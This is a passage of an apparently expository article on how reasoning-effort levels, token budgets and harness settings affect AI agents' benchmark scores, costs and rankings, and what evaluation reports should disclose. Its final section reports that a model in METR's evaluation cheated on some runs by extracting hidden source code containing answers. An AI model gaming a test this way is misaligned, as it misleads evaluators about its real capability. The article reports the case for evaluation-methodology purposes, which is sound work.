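The generation gap in this study also depends on the interface. In one variation, the agent chose from a few nearby destinations suggested by a trained navigation program instead of steering the robot directly. Opus 4.8 scored 65 and Opus 5 scored 70, which cut the gap from 15 points to 5. In SmartWay, a system with a fixed sequence of steps that queries the model only at set points, GPT-5.6 scored 4 points below GPT-5.5, so someone who tested these models only in SmartWay would conclude that the new generation was no better. A newer model's advantage may depend on being free to decide what to do next.

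The researchers also can't rule out that developers trained some of these models on the benchmark's routes. If newer models had more of this training, the gaps between generations would overstate their improvement in navigating unfamiliar buildings.

### One application built ninety times

In the navigation study, each model attempted many tasks but ran only once at raised effort. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, instead had agents build the same web application 90 times. The application is a shared board for collecting a team's comments after a project. A human evaluator graded 14 features, giving each 3 points if it worked at once, 2 if it worked after the agent received a description of the error, and 1 if it never worked. The maximum score is 42.

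These totals differed far more between model tiers than between effort levels. Anthropic's models averaged about 41 points, while two runs with Qwen models on a local computer scored 37 and 24. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's effort from high to xhigh increased its average from 41.0 to 41.8. Two Qwen runs are a small sample, and the tier gap is between a leading commercial model and a cheap local one, not between two generations.

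Total scores hardly differ between model generations. At high effort, with no extra tools or prompts, Opus 4.6 averaged 40.6 out of 42 and Opus 4.7 averaged 41.0. Both averages were so close to the maximum that there was little left to gain, and a feature that failed at first could still earn two of its three points. The models differ much more in how often all 14 features worked immediately.

| Model and effort | Perfect on the first try | Corrections needed per run |
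|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1.25 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 5 of 18 (28%) | 0.89 |
| Opus 4.7, xhigh | 16 of 18 (89%) | 0.17 |

The new generation added 23 percentage points and the extra effort level added 61, about 2.7 times as much. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference between generations and p < 0.001 for the difference between effort levels. In the simplest configuration, xhigh cost only about 9% more than high.

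Counting a run as a success only if all 14 features work exaggerates both the effort gap and the generation gap. If we count features individually, about 91% worked on the first try with Opus 4.6 at high effort, 94% with Opus 4.7 at high and 99% with Opus 4.7 at xhigh. The effort gap is still roughly twice the generation gap, but it is 5 points instead of the 61 points for whole runs.

Opus 4.6 has no xhigh level, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the older model with more effort could have beaten the newer one at high. The comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on SWE-bench Verified is incomplete in the same way, but the result is reversed, with xhigh raising the score only half as much as the new generation did.

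Mehta's result rests on a single application, and many of its failures had the same few causes, such as a database module that wouldn't compile inside a container. An effort level that reliably avoids one of these problems will look very good after 18 runs of the same task. The advantage also disappeared when the instructions included a paragraph asking for a polished visual design. Opus 4.7 then produced one perfect run out of six at high and one out of six at xhigh, while the older Opus 4.6 produced three out of six at high. These samples are tiny, and Mehta ran them several weeks after most of the others, but they are still a reason to doubt that xhigh improves coding in general more than a new model generation does.

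The two generations also failed in different places. At high effort, the container worked on the first try in 5 of 26 runs with Opus 4.6 and 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7, but failures in the local development environment rose from 1 of 26 to 10 of 24. The overall gap between two generations can therefore combine a large improvement and a large decline that partly cancel out.

### When effort changes which model ranks first

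A change in effort can reverse a ranking when one model's extra effort is worth more than the other model's lead. This applies to tiers of the same generation as well as to successive generations, and the GPT-5.6 family shows both outcomes. On DeepSWE, with up to two attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Luna at xhigh solved 70.6% of tasks and the larger Sol at low solved 59.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luna at xhigh scored 70.8% and stayed behind Sol at low, with 76.4%. If we treat Sol as the "newer" model in the first version of the ratio, it comes to

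(79.9 − 59.6) / (79.9 − 70.6) ≈ 2.2

on DeepSWE and

(82.0 − 76.4) / (82.0 − 70.8) = 0.5

on Terminal-Bench. Luna's lead on DeepSWE also came at about a quarter of the cost. At equal effort names, Sol was ahead on both benchmarks.

There is little published evidence of such reversals between successive generations. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 at max effort only matched Opus 4.8 at low effort. In the navigation study, no older model caught up with a newer one, although Fable 5 at max came within 5 points of Fable 5.1 at its default effort, a gap too small to settle with one run. A reversal seems most likely between neighbouring releases that differ by a few points, on tasks where scores at low effort are poor. It would be surprising after two or three generations. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by almost 27 points on the navigation routes, while max effort added at most 8 points to Opus 4.8's score,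 even counting every timed-out run as a success.

When two models have different default effort levels, testing both at their defaults can shrink or enlarge the gap between them. On Argo-Bench, Opus 5.5 led Sonnet 5.5 by about 15 points with both at high. Because Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Sonnet 5.5 to high, a tester who left the settings alone would measure a lead of only about 9 points. With Sonnet at xhigh and Opus at medium, Sonnet would lead by about 2 points, which is well within the noise but would reverse their order in a table.

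Codex's default effort levels affect the generation gaps in the navigation study in the same way. GPT-5.6 scored 56.7 on average at low effort, GPT-6 Sol scored 69.7 at medium, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75.0 at low. Effort rose between the first two models, which are 13.0 points apart, and fell between the last two, which are 5.3 points apart, so the two releases may have brought improvements closer in size than those gaps. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues state the defaults in an appendix, but the main results table does not show that the effort levels changed.

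Developers also publish comparisons at unequal effort levels on purpose. Anthropic's product page for Opus 5.5 reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 results with Opus 5.5 at xhigh and GPT-6 Astra at high. Anthropic discloses the levels, and the comparison isn't necessarily unfair. But if Opus 5.5's lead over Astra were smaller than Opus 5.5's gain from high to xhigh, Astra would rank first with both models at high. Readers can check this only if Anthropic also publishes Opus 5.5's score at high.

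## Choosing an effort level and reporting it

The extra cost of a higher effort level is easiest to see on always-solved tasks, which a model solves at every level tested. Because the low-effort run already passes, spending more on these tasks can't raise the score. Sun and colleagues compared the average cost at xhigh with the average cost at low on these tasks. A dash means they give only a chart.

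| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | — | 5.34× | 13.58× |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | — | — | 4.45× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.51× | 4.54× | 4.16× |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.04× | — | 5.20× |

Luna's DeepSWE figure is based on only four tasks because Luna solved so few at low effort. The other multiples range from 2.5 to 5.3, and a team that runs Sol at xhigh on everything pays roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as it needs to on easy tasks. The SWE-bench Pro column uses the original version of the benchmark, which had answer leakage. In the corrected version, the top level also cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest reasoning level across all eight models.

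### Where the money goes

On SWE-bench Pro, Sol cost $0.27 per always-solved task at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh. Input tokens accounted for $0.17 of the cost at low and $0.60 at xhigh, while output, including reasoning, rose from about $0.10 to $0.64. Input therefore made up a little under half of the 97-cent increase. Input cost rose because Sol made nearly twice as many calls per run at xhigh (28.4, up from 14.7) and the input for each call cost nearly twice as much (about 2.1 cents, up from 1.2).

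On DeepSWE, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost at every effort level, and reasoning tokens at most 15%. Input accounts for so much because the agent resends its whole history with every call. In the earlier 30-call example, the model reads 960,000 input tokens. Suppose it writes 500 tokens per call, or 15,000 in total, and output costs six times as much per token as input. Input is then 91% of the cost. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the share falls to about 63%.

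A limit on reasoning tokens can directly save only a small part of the cost of a long run. Fewer steps and shorter tool outputs save more.

### Switching reasoning off

Turning reasoning off can raise the cost. On always-solved tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and it made 21.5 calls per run instead of 5.4. Each call includes the growing history as input, so input costs rose about twelvefold, from 0.21 to 2.58 cents per task, while the number of calls rose about fourfold.

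This doesn't happen with every model and task. On the Open Library task, Sol needed 15 calls and $0.19 with reasoning off, compared with 27 calls and $1.00 at xhigh. A short pilot that compares the total cost of each run, not just its reasoning tokens, will show which case applies.

### The user's time

The bill from the provider also leaves out the time someone spends waiting. Sun and colleagues add it with the formula

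full cost = API cost + wN / (3600r),

where N is the number of output tokens, r is the model's speed in tokens per second and w is an hourly wage. They use $33.54, the average across all US occupations. With waiting included, Sol's $1.24 at xhigh on SWE-bench Pro becomes $4.62. The difference of $3.38 corresponds to about six minutes.

The formula assumes that the user does nothing else during those minutes, which is often wrong. The second term doesn't apply to someone who starts a batch of jobs in the evening. The formula also counts only the time the model spends generating text, so it underestimates the loss for a user who has to wait for a slow test suite. An interactive coding assistant and an overnight job can reasonably run at different effort levels even if the tasks are identical.

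### Fixed, self-selected or escalated

The simplest policy is to use one fixed effort level for every task. This makes costs fairly predictable, and a small effort sweep on the user's own tasks is enough to choose the level. But easy tasks then get as much effort as hard ones.

Sun and colleagues tested whether models could choose their own effort level. They showed each model the task description and the available levels, and told it to pick the lowest one at which it could still solve the task. Each choice cost about 0.4 cents, but the choices had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks with either method, and letting it choose cost 3.1% less than random assignment. A task description may not contain enough information to choose well, since a two-line bug report can lead to a two-line fix or to a day of work.

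Escalation (which Sun and colleagues call laddering) uses the result of a first attempt instead. The agent runs at the lowest level, and only if a check rejects the result does it start again at the highest. Let p be the share of tasks that pass at low effort, and let C_L and C_H be the average costs of a run at the low and high levels. If the failed tasks cost about as much at the high level as the others do, escalation costs

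C_L + (1 − p)C_H

per task. This is less than C_H when p is greater than C_L / C_H. With Sol's costs on SWE-bench Pro, that ratio is 0.27 / 1.24, so escalation would be cheaper than always using xhigh if low effort solved more than about 22% of the tasks. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because tasks that defeat an agent at low effort tend to be expensive ones.

On Terminal-Bench, escalation cost 5% to 31% less than always using the top level for Sol, Terra, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, but it cost more than always using the top level for the other four models. Escalation can save little when the low level is barely cheaper than the high one, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it cost 88% more. The retries can't have cost more than running every task at max, so the low-effort runs alone must have cost at least 88% as much as the max runs.

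Escalation also raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% at xhigh to 88.6% (apparently measured on 88 of the 89 tasks). Sun and colleagues report that escalation matched or beat the top level for every model and benchmark. Their method guaranteed this, because they reconstructed escalation from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low run or the top run had solved it.

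An escalated score isn't comparable to a single-run score, because it comes from two attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task will solve 84% of them if it can retry each failure once, with no change in effort. Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to check how much of the gain comes from the second attempt, giving every policy one retry after a failure. For GLM-5.2, the two effort levels are high and max.

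| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh | Cost of each extra task solved by starting at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% for $0.03 | 57.1% for $0.31 | 70.6% for $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% for $0.61 | 64.6% for $1.69 | 72.0% for $2.38 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% for $1.69 | 76.8% for $3.80 | 79.9% for $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% for $3.81 | 59.0% for $10.99 | 64.2% for $17.61 | $127 |
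| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% for $4.78 | 57.5% for $5.50 | 61.5% for $6.14 | $16 |

With the same number of attempts, escalation solved fewer tasks than two runs at the top level for all five models, but always cost less. The last column divides the extra cost of two top-level runs by the extra share of tasks they solve. For Sol, moving from two low runs to escalation costs about $12 per additional task solved, and moving from escalation to two xhigh runs costs about $73. A company that values a fixed bug at $50 should therefore escalate with Sol. With Luna, it should start at xhigh, because low effort rarely works and the extra tasks cost less than a dollar each. These prices are rough, since small errors in the success rates change them a lot.

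All of this depends on how accurate the check is. Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's own grader, which always agrees with the score because it determines the score, but most users don't have one. Suppose that low effort solves 50 of 100 tasks and the check wrongly accepts 10 of the 50 failures. The agent never retries those 10. If xhigh would have solved 4 of them, the score is 4 points lower than it would be with an accurate check, and the user also has 10 wrong answers marked as correct. A test suite that people wrote before the agent started is a reasonable check for a bug fix, but there may be nothing comparable for a market analysis.

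*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in tests of ten models. Extra parallel attempts helped less than they might have because of a "verification gap", in which an agent may generate a correct solution but submit a different one.

### Value for money or maximum capability

A user wants enough success at a reasonable price. But someone assessing whether a model could, for example, break into a company's network wants to know the most it can do, because an attacker may be willing to spend a great deal. A score at the default effort level and an ordinary budget can badly understate that maximum.

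The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much evaluations with a limited token budget underestimate what models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task, and in only half of these runs was it told whether each submission was correct. It could submit up to 999 times, and a run on a pass-or-fail task counted as a success if any submission was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the total token budget above the top of its usual range. FrontierMath consists of hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions, and HealthBench of medical conversations. The last column uses the gain per doubling of tokens, as in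 the earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

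Terminal-Bench gained nearly as much per doubling of its budget as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Its entry in the gain column is small because its budget rose by only 37%. SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, does seem close to flat. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is larger than the numbers above because the comparison starts at one million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, and goes up to ten million. Someone who already allows several million tokens per run should expect the smaller gain.

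Additional submissions raised coding scores more than tokens above the usual range did. Scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench from the first submission to the best total reached. On SWE-bench Pro, the gain was 16.0 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right and 12.7 when it didn't. These scores estimate what an agent can reach with repeated submissions, but they aren't comparable with the usual single-submission scores.

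The strongest evidence that fixed budgets understate capability comes from AISI's cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One somewhat weaker model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Across the models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so results at the smaller budget understated progress as well as ability. The two examples alone are weak evidence that newer models benefit more, because their gains were proportionally similar (seven times and six times). The agents in these tests could tell when they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, but much less so for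 many other jobs.

McFadyen and colleagues varied the total token budget but kept the effort setting fixed, at high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Their results therefore don't show whether a higher effort level would have helped. The Anthropic setting is puzzling, because xhigh first appeared with Opus 4.7, which came out after all three Claude models in the main study. Their software may have converted the label to a different setting. To find a model's maximum score, an assessor would need to vary both effort and budget, and should choose the best combination on one set of tasks and measure it on another. If the same tasks are used for both, the reported maximum will be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

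### What testers disclose

METR, a research organisation that measures the autonomous abilities of AI models, follows this last practice. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff choose a harness using a small development set, run each task in a larger test set six times, and then check whether the model had enough tokens. It mentions token and time limits but not reasoning effort.

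In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was unusually open about the token budget. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million, and plotted the time horizon against the tokens used. The 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and, in a less exact comparison, under an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness. However, METR didn't report which effort level it used, even though the model's launch had introduced a new one.

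Scores at the same effort level can also differ because of how the harness handles the model's reasoning and history. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of 2D puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history, Sol scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. Both runs used max effort, so "GPT-5.6 Sol at max" would be a correct label for either. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, and it didn't report the effect of each change separately, so we can't tell which mattered more. Still, an agent clearly gets less from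 max effort if it has to work out the game again before every move.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about effort levels. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 reports that the model scored 83.0% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as spreadsheets and presentations, while GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%. A note adds that GPT-5.4 ran at xhigh and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level in ChatGPT. Readers therefore know that the 12-point gap includes some difference in effort, but not how much. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 go further and chart at least some scores across effort levels. Artificial Analysis has perhaps the simplest solution, which is to list GPT-5.4 at xhigh, at low and without reasoning as three separate entries.

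### What a report should state

A report of an agent's score should include the following:

- the exact model version, its effort level, and whether that level is the default in the product or API tested
- the thinking mode (off, adaptive or with a fixed budget), and any extra mode such as "pro" or several agents in parallel
- the limits on tokens and cost, per call and per run, and how the tester scored runs that reached them
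- the time limits, and the share of runs they stopped at each effort level
- the harness and its version, including whether it keeps reasoning between calls and how it shortens a long history
- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, a best result or the outcome of retries
- the average input, cached, output and reasoning tokens per task
- the score at two or more effort levels, ideally including the default, with the result for each task.

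Per-task results take up little space in a data file, and other researchers need them to run a paired test between two effort levels.

We can apply the list to the time horizon that METR (2026) published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimated 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. It named the set of tasks and the type of harness, but not the effort level, thinking mode, token budget, time limit, number of runs, or number of tokens used, and it gave no results at a second effort level for comparison. METR usually makes six runs per task, and probably did here. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, and METR didn't specify which one produced the estimate. Sol has six effort levels, with medium as the default, so readers can't tell whether 11.3 hours is what most users get or close to the model's maximum.

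In this case, though, the treatment of cheating creates more doubt than the effort level does. METR counted a run as a failure if the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. If those runs count as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours, and if they are left out, it is 71 hours. METR says it considers none of these figures robust. It reports the effect of that choice in full, and could have reported the settings in one more sentence, such as "high effort (default medium), standard mode, up to 32 million tokens and 24 hours per run, six runs per task", with the real values filled in.
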